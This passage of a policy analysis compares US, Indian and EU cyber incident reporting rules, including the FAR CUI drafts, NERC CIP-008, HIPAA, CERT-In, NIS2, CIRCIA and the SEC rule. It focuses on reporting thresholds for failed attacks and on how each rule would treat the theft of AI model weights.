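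The first draft of the FAR rule on controlled unclassified information (CUI), from January 2025, would have required contractors to report "suspected or confirmed" incidents within eight hours of discovery, according to Ward & Berry's *The FAR Overhaul's CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking*. The revised draft of June 2026, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), allows 72 hours and no longer mentions suspected incidents.

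A CUI incident is now the unauthorised disclosure, improper modification or improper destruction of CUI "in any form or medium", or unauthorised access to the information system that holds it. A contractor would therefore report a hostile login to such a system even if the intruder opened no files, but not an attack that the login page rejected. Marking a document wrongly isn't an incident unless the mistake leads to a disclosure, modification or destruction.

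Unlike the DFARS clause, this definition covers the employee with the printed drawings. It also covers an employee who is allowed to handle CUI but looks at some without a lawful government purpose. But it has no equivalent of the clause's "potentially adverse effect", and it leaves out attacks that only make a system unavailable.

| Event at a contractor that holds protected information | DFARS clause | FAR Case 2021-017, 2023 proposal | FAR CUI rule, 2026 proposal |
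|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected password guesses | No, on the strict reading | Yes, read literally | No |
| Rejected guesses that lock staff out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malware isolated soon after it installs itself | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Suspicious login, not yet explained | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Intruder inside, copying blocked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee leaves with printed documents | No | Probably not | Yes |

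The FAR Council gives two main reasons for moving from eight hours to 72. The longer period matches DFARS and CIRCIA, the critical infrastructure law. It also gives contractors time to provide accurate information and to "determine whether the event qualifies as a CUI incident".

The second reason implies that the 72 hours start when a contractor discovers a suspicious event, because the contractor would need part of that time for the decision only if the hours were already running while it investigated. The clause requires a report of "any CUI incident" within 72 hours of discovery, which leaves the same doubt about "discovery" as GSA's wording. The Council's explanation is useful evidence of what it intended, but contractors will sign only the clause, so a cautious contractor would count from the first suspicion.

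After discovering an incident, a contractor must determine which CUI was accessed or "could have" been accessed. The draft therefore still covers possible access to data, even though it no longer requires reports of suspected incidents.

Some companies still find 72 hours too short. Starks reports that the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 calendar days, arguing that the shorter limit would be difficult and costly to meet. A month would allow a fuller report but give an agency little chance to act while the intruder was still inside. An unnamed industry source told Starks that the 72-hour figure was "largely a policy decision" and was not based on any study of what works best.

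Under the draft, contractors send defence reports to the Defense Department's website and civilian reports to CISA, and notify the contracting officer separately. The US Chamber of Commerce told the FAR Council that it would prefer a single hub. As in GSA's clause, a cloud provider's report under FedRAMP's procedures can replace another report, but only if the provider has actually made it.

Lawyers told Starks in October 2026 that the final CUI rule could arrive by the end of the year. The Council's change of mind may also indicate what will happen to FAR Case 2021-017, a 2023 proposal that had the same eight-hour limit and similarly covered unconfirmed incidents. Largely the same agencies are responsible for both rules, and their argument for matching DFARS and CIRCIA applies equally to the 2023 proposal.

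### What the official estimates measure

The Defense Department has published estimates that resemble a count of cyber incident reports: 1,971 respondents submit 16,223 responses a year, averaging 0.42 hours each, for a total of 6,770 hours. The figures come from a Federal Register notice of January 2026, which PRIA's *DoD Demands Cyber Incident Reports* (2026) summarises.

These figures are burden estimates, which agencies prepare to show how much time their paperwork takes, not counts of attacks. PRIA's headline is about whether contractors report cyber incidents 16,000 times a year, but the same notice also covers bidders' statements on whether they expect to use cloud computing and some bidders' explanations of why they want to depart from a NIST security standard. Many of the 16,223 responses are probably routine statements, because the estimated average of 25 minutes is very short for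 an account of a break-in. DoD, GSA, and NASA allowed four hours for each submission under their 2023 proposal.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors already report under the DFARS clause. The 1,971 respondents would also be a small share of them, under 3 per cent. That could mean that few contractors suffer incidents, that many fail to detect or report them, or that the department's estimate is poor. The figures do not help to choose between these explanations.

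The estimates for the 2023 proposal have a different weakness, which is that they rely on an incident rate that is probably too low. The agencies started from 94,035 companies with federal contracts and assumed that 75 per cent of them supply or use some information technology in that work. Based on historical data, they then assumed that 4 per cent of those would have a reportable incident, which gave 2,821 companies making four submissions each, or 11,284 a year. But under the proposed definition, a company would have an incident whenever it found a single piece of malware on one of its systems, and probably more than 4 per cent of companies do so in a year. If contractors followed the definition literally, CISA would probably receive far more reports than the agencies predicted.

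### Whether the rules protect model weights

None of the three definitions mentions model weights, so the answer depends on what the model is for and where the developer stores it.

Under DFARS, technical information includes data sets and computer software, and a file of weights could reasonably count as either. But to be covered defense information, it must also be subject to government controls and connected to the contract. The weights of a general-purpose commercial model probably fail the first condition, even if the department uses the model every day. The weights of a model that a contractor trained on controlled drawings to help design a missile would probably meet both. If a law restricted exports of a commercial model's weights, they might also be covered, because Mayer Brown lists export-controlled technical data as a common example of CUI.

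The June 2026 CUI draft excludes commercial weights more clearly. CUI doesn't include information in a contractor's own systems that neither came from an agency nor was created for one. The FAR Council also added an exception for information that a contractor creates or possesses, unless a law, regulation or governmentwide policy specifically requires the contractor to control it. The weights of a model built for an agency could still qualify as CUI, but the agency would need to identify them as CUI on a form attached to the contract, because the contractor generally has to safeguard only what the form lists.

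A developer may also have to report an attack on its weights under either rule because of what else is stored on the same system. If it keeps its commercial model's weights on a system that also holds controlled defence documents, an intruder who enters that system and tries to copy the weights has caused a reportable incident, even if the copying fails and the weights themselves do not count as protected information. If the developer keeps its government work on a separate system, which is good security practice, an intruder could take the weights from the main system without triggering either rule.

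The 2023 proposal would close this gap, because it does not depend on the type of information. It covers incidents involving a product or service that includes information technology, or "the information system used in developing or providing the product or service". That description includes a server that stores the weights of a model sold to an agency and the computing cluster that trained the model. The developer would have to report both Thursday's blocked transfer and Saturday's theft to CISA, and it would have eight hours to report even a suspicion of either. If the final rule drops the reference to development systems, a developer could again argue that an attack on its training cluster did not concern its government customers.

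## Rules that name attempts

The 2023 FAR proposal would cover failed attacks only because it defines an incident so broadly. Other rules mention attempts explicitly, and their drafters had to account for the number of attempts, because any system on the open internet receives scans and hostile login attempts all day. Under the North American power-grid standard, each utility decides which attempts are serious enough to report. Health-care vendors in the United States give notice of routine attempts once, in advance, in their contracts. India requires reports of targeted scans of critical systems within six hours, and the European Union lets victims choose whether to report near misses.

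### Why FERC ordered utilities to report failed attacks

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the companies that run the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those standards for the United States. Under the older incident standard, CIP-008-5, utilities had to report only incidents that had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", meaning the jobs that keep the grid running. Utilities reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016.

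FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), also called Order No. 848, treated this lack of reports as a sign that the reporting threshold was flawed. Other channels had received reports over the same period. The Department of Energy's disturbance form recorded four cyber incidents in 2016, two suspected and two actual, and a Homeland Security team responded to 59 in the energy sector, although that figure includes oil and gas. NERC itself had recommended counting "zero-consequence incidents that might be precursors to something more serious". The threshold was also narrower than the Federal Power Act's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which already included attempts to disrupt the grid's essential computers.

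FERC told NERC to require reports of incidents that "compromise, or attempt to compromise" an electronic security perimeter or the equipment that controls or monitors access across it. The perimeter is the logical border around a network that holds grid control systems. The equipment includes firewalls, intrusion detectors and the servers that check passwords. FERC specifically included equipment that performs authentication or alerting.

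Several commenters objected to the number of attempts they would have to report. EnergySec, an industry security group, said that most failed logins are benign and that their number is "orders of magnitude larger" than anyone should have to report. ITC, a transmission company, described a steady stream of phishing emails, firewall probes and malware with almost no chance of success. It accepted having to report attempts on the perimeter itself but wanted to report only actual breaches of the access equipment. The power company NRG asked that "attempt" be defined as something more serious than a port scan, in which software checks which of a network's entry points are open.

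FERC replied that the equipment should be separate from a utility's business network, so hostile traffic would reach it less often. This is a good answer if utilities do separate their networks. FERC also argued that the extra burden would be small because utilities already had to log failed logins. That argument is weaker, because software writes the log automatically but a person has to decide which entries were attacks.

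Under the order's brief guidance, an attempted compromise includes "an unauthorized access attempt or other confirmed suspicious activity". Read literally, the first half covers one wrong password typed by an intruder. The second half presumably requires someone to confirm that the activity is suspicious, but not that it was hostile. FERC also said that malware infecting the perimeter or its access equipment would count as an attempted compromise. Most people would say that an attacker who has installed malware has already succeeded at something, so an "attempt" under the grid standard can include a partly successful attack.

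NERC wanted to collect the information through a standing data request, which it could revise more easily than a standard. FERC insisted on a standard because it could review, approve and enforce one, but left the exact threshold to NERC's drafters.

### Each utility writes its own test

The first draft of NERC's *CIP-008-6* (2018) proposed a separate category, "Reportable Attempted Cyber Security Incident", for attempts on the perimeter, the access equipment or a reliability task. According to NERC's *CIP-008-6 Consideration of Comments* (2018), commenters asked what an attempt was, and the drafters changed the text to make clear that each utility would determine this through its own processes.

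The final standard, CIP-008-6, took effect on 1 January 2021. It requires a utility's incident plan to include "criteria to evaluate and define attempts to compromise", and the utility then applies those criteria to each incident it finds. One utility might report twenty rejected logins in an hour at the gateway to its control network, while another might report them only if the attacker had used a real employee's username. Both could comply if each could justify its criteria and had followed them.

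The standard gives a utility one hour to report a compromise and until the end of the next calendar day to report an attempt. Both deadlines run from when the utility decides what happened. If it decides on Tuesday that Monday's password guesses were an attempt, it has until the end of Wednesday to report them. The report goes to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC operates. It must describe the attack's method, how far the attacker got or tried to get, and the effect on operations that the attacker achieved or sought.

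Both periods start when the utility makes its determination, not when it first sees the activity. NERC's definition of a cyber security incident includes a "suspicious event", so it covers suspected attacks, but a suspicion doesn't start either period until someone has applied the criteria to it. If the analyst in the hypothetical intrusion had worked for a utility and dismissed Tuesday's alert in the same way, neither period would have started.

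### Seventeen reports in five years

According to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025), utilities submitted two reports under the new standard in 2021, eight in 2022, and three each in 2023 and 2024. All 16 were about attempts. In 2025 the E-ISAC received one qualifying report, the fewest of any year on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

Two of the three reports from 2024 were about failed logins. In one, a utility's monitoring software raised 20 alerts about rejected attempts to reach a control system through an intermediate server. The attempts came from internet addresses in Wyoming and Florida but used the same username, so the utility concluded that one attacker made them all. In the other, attackers trying to guess passwords for a utility's remote-access service locked out an unspecified number of users. A second wave about a month later locked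 out roughly 20 accounts. The third report described a foreign address scanning the network that supervises grid equipment until the firewall blocked it.

None of these attacks affected the grid. The lockouts strained the utility's IT service desk, but NERC classed them as attempts because nobody had reached a control system. The utility put both waves in one report, and the annual totals count reports rather than attacks.

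The totals may also include attackers who got into a system, because FERC had placed malware infections in the "attempt" category. Malware was the most common method, accounting for about 38 per cent of the 16 reports.

FERC expected a "measured broadening" of reporting, but NERC soon noticed that the number of reports had hardly changed. It reviewed its audit records and sent questionnaires to about 30 utilities. NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) found that most of them had sound procedures, trained staff and advanced detection tools. It attributed the problem to the standard's wording, which allowed "subjective criteria" for attempts. Most utilities' programmes also left some discretion to staff. The review recommended a minimum threshold, but not one so prescriptive that utilities would have to report every port scan, phishing email or file flagged by antivirus software.

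In comments published by NERC (2022), Minnkota Power Cooperative objected that the study did not clearly show that any incidents had gone unreported. The criticism was fair, because although the study showed that utilities had discretion, a low count could also mean that few attackers reach these isolated networks, as FERC had predicted.

Better evidence came from NERC's compliance staff, who told the team revising the standard that utilities were leaving out attempts because of how long the attempts had lasted or because the utilities judged that they had no effect on the grid, according to NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team* (2025). The notes don't record how many attempts this involved. If the staff were right, some utilities had brought back the test that FERC ordered NERC to drop. A failed attack usually has no effect on operations,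 so a utility that reports only attempts that have an effect will rarely report any.

The drafting team struggled to write a better test. It considered requiring utilities' criteria to cover at least the "events, alerts, or alarms" that other grid standards already make them detect, but agreed that this would not solve the problem (NERC, 2025). It also discussed how a utility could determine an attacker's intent. A member from the Bonneville Power Administration suggested a definition that did not depend on intent, under which an attempt would be an action that "circumvents, disables, or renders ineffective" a required security control, whatever its practical effect on the grid.

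An engineer could apply that test without guessing at anyone's motives. But it would cover only attacks that got past at least one defence, which would probably exclude all three of the 2024 reports. This might be a sensible threshold, since a broken control is a weakness that other utilities may share. It would also cover a narrower range of attempts than FERC described in 2018.

In July 2025 the team voted that its revised definitions were ready for informal comment, and NERC planned to open the comment period on 16 September. The next approved version of the standard, CIP-008-7, still requires a utility to identify an attempt by "applying the criteria" in its own plan, according to the text that NERC reproduced for the team. CIP-008-7 and ten other standards revised for virtual machines take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026*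 (2026). Unless the team's work supersedes it, utilities will continue to set their own criteria after that date.

### Health data and the standing notice

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs patient information held by US hospitals, insurers and other health organisations. It also binds their "business associates", the vendors that handle this information for them. An AI company that summarises a hospital's patient notes would normally be a business associate.

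HIPAA's Security Rule defines a security incident as "the attempted or successful unauthorized access, use, disclosure, modification, or destruction of information", or interference with a system's operations. A hospital's contract with a vendor must require the vendor to report "any security incident of which it becomes aware". Taken literally, this requirement would make the vendor tell every hospital it serves about every hostile password guess. But the rule sets no deadline or format for reporting incidents that fall short of a breach, so the parties can settle those details themselves.

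Many contracts between hospitals and vendors cover unsuccessful attacks with a standing notice. The vendor states in the contract that such attacks happen all the time, and the hospital agrees that it will get no other notice of them. The usual examples are failed logins, port scans and pings, which are short messages that check whether a computer is reachable. The notice normally applies only if the attack doesn't lead to patient information being accessed, used or disclosed without authorisation. Under such a clause, a failed login counts as reported before it happens, possibly by several years. Some AI vendors' customer terms contain similar exceptions for failed logins.

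This solves the problem of volume, but the hospital can't tell an ordinary week from one in which somebody tried ten thousand passwords on its doctors' accounts. The parties can reduce this weakness by agreeing on periodic summaries or by excluding targeted campaigns from the standing notice. The Security Rule still requires the vendor to "identify and respond to suspected or known security incidents" and to document them and their outcomes, so a record should exist if investigators later need it.

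A separate HIPAA rule requires notice of breaches, but not of failed attacks. A breach is an impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient information that compromises its security or privacy. The rule covers only "unsecured" information, which excludes properly encrypted records. A vendor must notify the hospital of a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. The hospital must notify the patients, also within 60 days, and the Department of Health and Human Services. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the hospital must also notify the local media.

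Suppose Tuesday's intruder used a valid password to open an account containing patient notes. The login succeeded, so the standing notice doesn't cover it. Once the vendor knows that an outsider had impermissible access to the notes, the Breach Notification Rule presumes a breach unless the vendor or the hospital can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. They must consider at least four factors:

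- what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients;
- who received or used it;
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

Uncertainty about what the intruder did therefore counts in favour of notice.

The rule also covers the analyst who closes the alert without calling anyone. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knows of it, or "by exercising reasonable diligence would have known" of it. GSA's drafts had no such test. A regulator could argue that reasonable diligence included one telephone call, and count the 60 days from Tuesday. But in this story the weights were stolen only four days later, well before the 60 days would run out.

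### India's six-hour list

On 28 April 2022, India's national agency for cyber incidents, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), issued directions under the Information Technology Act. Service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies must report any of 20 listed types of incident "within 6 hours of noticing such incidents" or being told of them. Under rules from 2013, reports were due within a reasonable time.

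The first item is "Targeted scanning/probing of critical networks/systems". A scan is usually reconnaissance before an attempt to get in, so this duty starts earlier in an attack than any other discussed here. CERT-In limited the volume of reports with two adjectives. "Targeted" excludes scans by software that sweeps the whole internet and happens to reach the company, and "critical" excludes scans of its less important systems. Both require judgement, and the company has only six hours to work out whether the sender chose it or found it by chance, which it often can't tell.

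Under the last entry on the list, a company must report "Attacks or malicious/suspicious activities affecting" systems, servers, software or applications related to AI and machine learning. The attack does not have to succeed, and the word "suspicious" means the entry also covers unconfirmed attacks. Tuesday's strange login would probably qualify if the account gave access to the developer's models, and Thursday's blocked transfer certainly would. Monday's password guesses are less clear, because a developer could argue that rejected passwords do not "affect" a system.

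A server that stores model weights is plainly related to AI, although the entry does not name weights. A developer subject to the directions would therefore have to report an attempt to steal weights even if no customer data was at risk. GSA's clause does not clearly require this. Other items, such as unauthorised access and data leaks, would also cover a completed theft.

Industry groups objected to both the six-hour deadline and the list of reportable incidents. The Information Technology Industry Council, a US-based trade association, argued in May 2022 that probes and scans are routine and that reports of them would overwhelm CERT-In with insignificant information. It asked for a 72-hour deadline instead. A coalition of international business associations made similar complaints later that month.

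CERT-In kept the six-hour deadline but relaxed the duty in an FAQ published in May 2022. A company could send whatever information it had by the deadline and add the rest within a reasonable time. CERT-In also tied the deadline to more serious cases, including severe attacks on public information infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect human safety. In June it postponed the start date for small businesses to 25 September 2022.

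These answers leave the status of scans uncertain. The directions still list targeted scanning, but a scan that finds nothing does not easily fit any of the more serious cases, so a company could conclude that the six-hour limit doesn't apply to such a scan. However, CERT-In presented its answers as an explanation, not an amendment, so a cautious company would follow the list. The lenient reading is more practical for both CERT-In and companies, but anyone who reads only the directions would not know about it.

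### The EU's voluntary channel for near misses

The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Unusually, it defines a near miss in law, as an event that could have compromised the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, but that was "successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise".

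The first half of that phrase covers events stopped by a defence, as when a filter blocks a transfer. The second half covers events that did no harm for some other reason, perhaps because the attacker made a mistake or lost interest. The event must also have been capable of causing a compromise, so password guesses with no chance of success probably would not qualify.

NIS2 requires organisations to report significant incidents, but reporting near misses is voluntary. Article 30 allows an organisation to notify its national authority or response team of near misses, cyber threats and lesser incidents. Organisations outside the directive's scope may use the same channel, so an AI developer that NIS2 doesn't regulate could still report a failed attempt to steal its model weights. Authorities may deal with compulsory reports first, which keeps large numbers of minor reports from delaying urgent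 work.

Under the directive, a voluntary report also must not create any obligation the organisation would not otherwise have had. This rule is meant to remove a reason for staying silent. The protection does not affect criminal investigations or prosecutions. It also doesn't cancel existing duties, so a company whose "near miss" turns out to be a significant incident still has to meet the compulsory deadlines. National contact points include near misses in the anonymised summaries they send every three months to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so other organisations can benefit from a report without learning who made it.

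FERC considered and rejected voluntary reporting for the US grid. Electricity companies' trade associations had argued that a compulsory rule would divert staff from existing information-sharing programmes to paperwork, but FERC found no convincing explanation of why it would. Other commenters said that voluntary reporting had already failed to reveal the threats. Later figures weaken FERC's case somewhat, since a compulsory rule that let each utility choose its own criteria produced at most eight reports a year. But the figures don't show that voluntary reporting would have produced more.

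The voluntary channel works best when the victim knows that the attack failed. It is less suited to Tuesday's alert, because an unexplained login may be harmless, a near miss or an intrusion in progress. On Thursday, only the attempted theft was a near miss, so a company that reported the blocked transfer through the voluntary channel would still have to decide whether the intrusion behind it was significant enough to require a report.

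## Rules that require serious effects

The European Union lets victims decide whether to report a near miss. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) doesn't require US companies to report near misses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose only the incidents that matter to investors. Under both sets of US rules, the duty to report depends on how badly an attack affected the victim, so a company may not have to report a successful attack.

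### CIRCIA drops "imminently"

CIRCIA starts from homeland security law's general definition of an incident, an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," information or an information system (U.S. Code, 2024). This definition closely resembles FISMA's jeopardy test but has no equivalent of FISMA's violation test, which can cover a burst of rejected passwords.

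Congress then narrowed the definition further in CIRCIA. The U.S. Code excludes from CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident any occurrence that "imminently, but not actually, jeopardizes" information or systems. In NIST's example, stolen administrator credentials at a software provider put its customers in imminent danger, but those customers have no incident to report under CIRCIA.

The statute also sets a minimum level of severity. It tells CISA to define which incidents must be reported, but the definition must "require the occurrence of" one of several serious effects. CISA concluded that it could raise this threshold but not lower it. On that reading, the final rule can't require companies to report failed attacks.

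A failed attack can still lead to a compulsory report if the victim pays a ransom. For example, a company that pays an extortionist who threatened to shut down its network must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the shutdown never happens.

### The four effects

In its proposed rule, CISA (2024) defined a "substantial cyber incident" as one that leads to any of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information system or network;
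- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes;
- a disruption of its ability to do business, run industrial operations or deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised supplier.

Whether a loss is substantial would depend on factors such as the type and volume of the data and how long the loss lasted. Persistent access by an outsider would typically count as substantial. Brief access could also count if the intruder reached something valuable, such as the server that manages a network's accounts (the domain controller). In the hypothetical intrusion, one night inside one engineer's account might not count. By Thursday the intruder had been inside for two days and had read confidential documents, so the company would probably have to report it. The blocked transfer alone would not require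 a report.

The second effect mainly concerns physical danger and essential services. CISA's examples include an attack that makes a release of hazardous material more likely and one that blocks emergency calls. The third effect does not qualify "disruption" with a word such as "substantial", but CISA interpreted it as excluding minor disruptions and asked commenters whether to add such a word.

The fourth effect has no severity threshold. It covers access through a cloud provider, another company that hosts data, or a managed service provider, which runs other companies' IT systems. It also covers supply chain compromises, such as malware hidden in a software update. If Tuesday's intruder had used credentials stolen from the company's IT contractor, the company would have to report the access whatever its loss, but if the intruder had phished the engineer's password, it would have to decide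 whether the loss was substantial.

CISA justified the difference by citing the attacks on the software companies SolarWinds and Kaseya. An attack through a supplier can do little damage to each customer and still be serious for the country. CISA can measure how far such an attack has spread only if the customers report it. The supplier would have to report only if the rule covered it and it suffered one of the four effects.

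### CISA's own examples

CISA listed ten incidents that would probably be reportable and five that probably would not. The table pairs some of them by type of attack.

| Type of attack | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | An intruder uses a managed service provider's credentials to enter business systems | An attacker phishes one user's password, but multifactor authentication stops its use |
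| Malicious software | Malware encrypts a core business system | Antivirus software quarantines malware before it runs |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Customers lose the service for an extended period | A non-critical public website goes down briefly |
| Exploiting a software flaw | The attack causes extended downtime | The company detects the attack quickly and stops it before much else happens |

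CISA also excluded blocked phishing emails, failed attempts to gain access and routine scans that show no evidence of penetration. These attacks all failed, whereas the attacker in the table's last example exploited a flaw. CISA would still exclude that incident because the company limited the damage.

Requiring reports only for incidents with serious effects gives CISA a less complete picture of how attackers get in. A company with good monitoring may stop a new technique early and have nothing to report, even if the same technique causes reportable harm at a company with poor monitoring. CISA can still learn of the stopped attack if the company reports it voluntarily, which the proposal encourages.

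### Reasonable belief and the 72 hours

The U.S. Code gives a company 72 hours to report after it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, and bars CISA from setting an earlier deadline. So although CIRCIA requires an attack to have had serious effects, the company doesn't need proof of those effects before it has to report.

CISA explained this standard mainly through incidents whose cause is unclear. Suppose a company's service fails for a day and its engineers can't tell whether an attacker or a faulty update caused it. If the company reasonably believes that the cause may have been unlawful, it must report the failure without waiting to find out. If it knows that its own update caused the failure, it has nothing to report. CISA argued that it couldn't warn other organisations in time if victims waited for confirmation.

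The standard is less helpful when the cause is clear but the effect isn't, as when a company knows that somebody broke in but not whether the intruder took anything. The model definition that DHS proposed in 2023 covered such cases by including incidents still under investigation that "could reasonably lead to" a serious effect. CISA left those words out because the statute requires the effect to have occurred. A company in this position must judge whether it reasonably believes its loss was substantial, and CISA encourages it to report or call the agency if it is unsure.

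The analyst who dismissed Tuesday's alert believed that the engineer was travelling, so CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period would probably not have started. HIPAA treats a breach as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it, but CIRCIA refers to what the company believes. CISA could argue that a company can't avoid a reasonable belief by refusing to look at the evidence. That argument would be easier to make about a week of ignored alerts than about one mistaken assumption.

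A first report can be incomplete. The company must promptly send a supplement whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident.

### Too many reports, or too few

Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises commenters' objection that the definition would "flood CISA with low-impact reporting". CISA had argued in the proposal that the statutory minimum was already high enough to keep out routine incidents.

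CISA invited critics to online town halls, which it had postponed from the spring because of a lapse in its parent department's funding. More than 1,200 people took part over four days in June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). Several speakers repeated that the standard would produce too many reports of little value, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). CISA didn't promise to change the standard, but repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording and objective criteria. When speakers complained about how much they would have to report within 72 hours, CISA pointed out that they could add details later.

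The objection is weak for failed attacks, because the proposal already excludes them. It is stronger for the fourth effect, because one compromised supplier could lead thousands of customers to report almost the same event. CISA wants to see how far such an attack has spread, but it might learn this with less effort from a very short form for customers that suffered no other effect.

The volume of reports also depends on how many organisations must report. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It defined this group broadly because Congress had limited the types of incident it could ask about. CISA argued that if it also narrowed the group, it would receive too few reports to identify trends.

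Objective criteria would make the rule easier to apply, but criteria based only on downtime or the number of customers affected could exclude the theft of model weights. The statute also requires CISA to consider the "type, volume, and sensitivity of the data", so CISA has a basis for keeping a criterion that covers valuable secrets.

### The final rule is still under review

CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The government had not published the text, so the public could not tell whether the rule still included the four effects. The reporting form that CISA updated that month is separate from CIRCIA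 and creates no new duty.

Fein and colleagues say the review can take up to 90 days and doubt that the requirements will change substantially. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Until it does, companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The statute lets a report to another federal agency replace one to CISA if the content and timing are substantially similar and the two agencies have agreed to share reports. The 2024 proposal didn't identify any existing rule that would qualify. A defence contractor would therefore have to report the same break-in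 to both the Defense Department and CISA unless the two agencies made a sharing agreement.

### The SEC's materiality test

The SEC adopted its incident disclosure rule in 2023 to inform investors. It applies to companies that file public reports under US securities law, mainly those with publicly traded shares. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that these companies would still have to make SEC disclosures once CIRCIA's rule takes effect.

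The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. A series of related occurrences can count as one incident, so a company can't avoid disclosure by treating each step of a campaign as a separate minor event. The occurrence may also be an accident, such as an employee unintentionally exposing customers' data.

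The definition is broad, but a company has to disclose an incident only if it is material. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would see it as significantly changing the total mix of available information. The SEC told companies to consider more than financial harm, including damage to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the risk of lawsuits. A blocked attack will rarely be material, although the rule doesn't expressly exclude attempts.

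A company must file a public notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. To prevent companies from putting off this decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. A company can't wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to decide. The SEC's guidance mentions attacks on a company's "crown jewels", where the importance of what was affected may be enough to show that the incident is material before the company knows the full extent of the attack.

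The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material or reasonably likely impact on the company. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. It can also delay the notice, initially for up to 30 days, if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

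### Stolen weights, with every service running

Suppose an AI developer confirms that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model. The developer's services keep running, no customer data is missing, and revenue hasn't fallen.

CISA's proposal has no category for AI companies, but it would almost certainly cover a leading developer. It would apply to any organisation that is too large to count as a small business and operates in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology. It would also cover a smaller developer that knowingly supplied IT products or services to the federal government, directly or through a reseller. That developer would have to report any substantial incident, even one that didn't affect its government customers. The proposal would therefore cover the loss of a supplier's model weights alone, which GSA's clause probably doesn't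 require the supplier to report.

Many town hall participants wanted CISA to remove the size test. Without it, a large developer with no federal customers would be covered only if it met another criterion. One such criterion covers makers of software with "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". An AI agent that operates a customer's computer might qualify, but a chatbot on a website might not.

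The theft would probably be a substantial incident because of the first effect, the loss of confidentiality. CISA listed the intentional exfiltration of sensitive data as an example of a reportable incident and stated that "meaningful exfiltration" would typically count. Sensitivity is one of the factors, and few files are more valuable to a developer than its model's weights, though the developer could argue that it lost a single file and that no individuals were affected. Service was not interrupted, but that rules out only the third effect.

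In the timetable used earlier, the copy finished at noon on Saturday, the company noticed strange traffic at noon on Monday, and it confirmed the theft at noon on Friday. If its staff reasonably believed by noon on Tuesday that somebody had taken the weights, the report to CISA would be due at noon on Friday. If they believed this only once they had confirmed the theft, the report would be due the following Monday. CISA would then have 24 hours to share it with other appropriate federal agencies. CISA's regular public reports on incidents would contain only aggregated, anonymised findings.

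Under the SEC's rule, whether a developer must disclose the theft of a model's weights depends on which company is the victim. The theft is a cybersecurity incident for any listed developer. It would probably be material to a company that earns most of its money from the stolen model, because a competitor could now run the model without paying to train it. Alphabet and Meta are listed and develop frontier models, but they earn most of their revenue from advertising. Either could more plausibly conclude that the theft wouldn't matter enough to investors to be material, even if it posed the same danger to the public.

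If a listed developer decided on the Friday that the theft was material, it would have to file by the following Thursday. If it reasonably took until the next Wednesday to decide, the deadline would be the Tuesday after that. CISA could therefore know about the theft more than a week before investors did.

A privately held developer would generally not have to file with the SEC, however dangerous the stolen model was. A listed company that had invested in the developer wouldn't have to file an incident notice either if the break-in affected only the developer's own systems, because the SEC's definition covers systems that the listed company owns or uses.

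## Enacted frontier AI rules and stolen model weights

Frontier AI laws apply to anyone who trains the most capable models, including unlisted companies that the SEC's rule does not cover. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that explicitly mentions model weights, but a developer must report a theft only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. The European Union's code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, gives signatories five days to report the theft itself.

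### California's four kinds of incident

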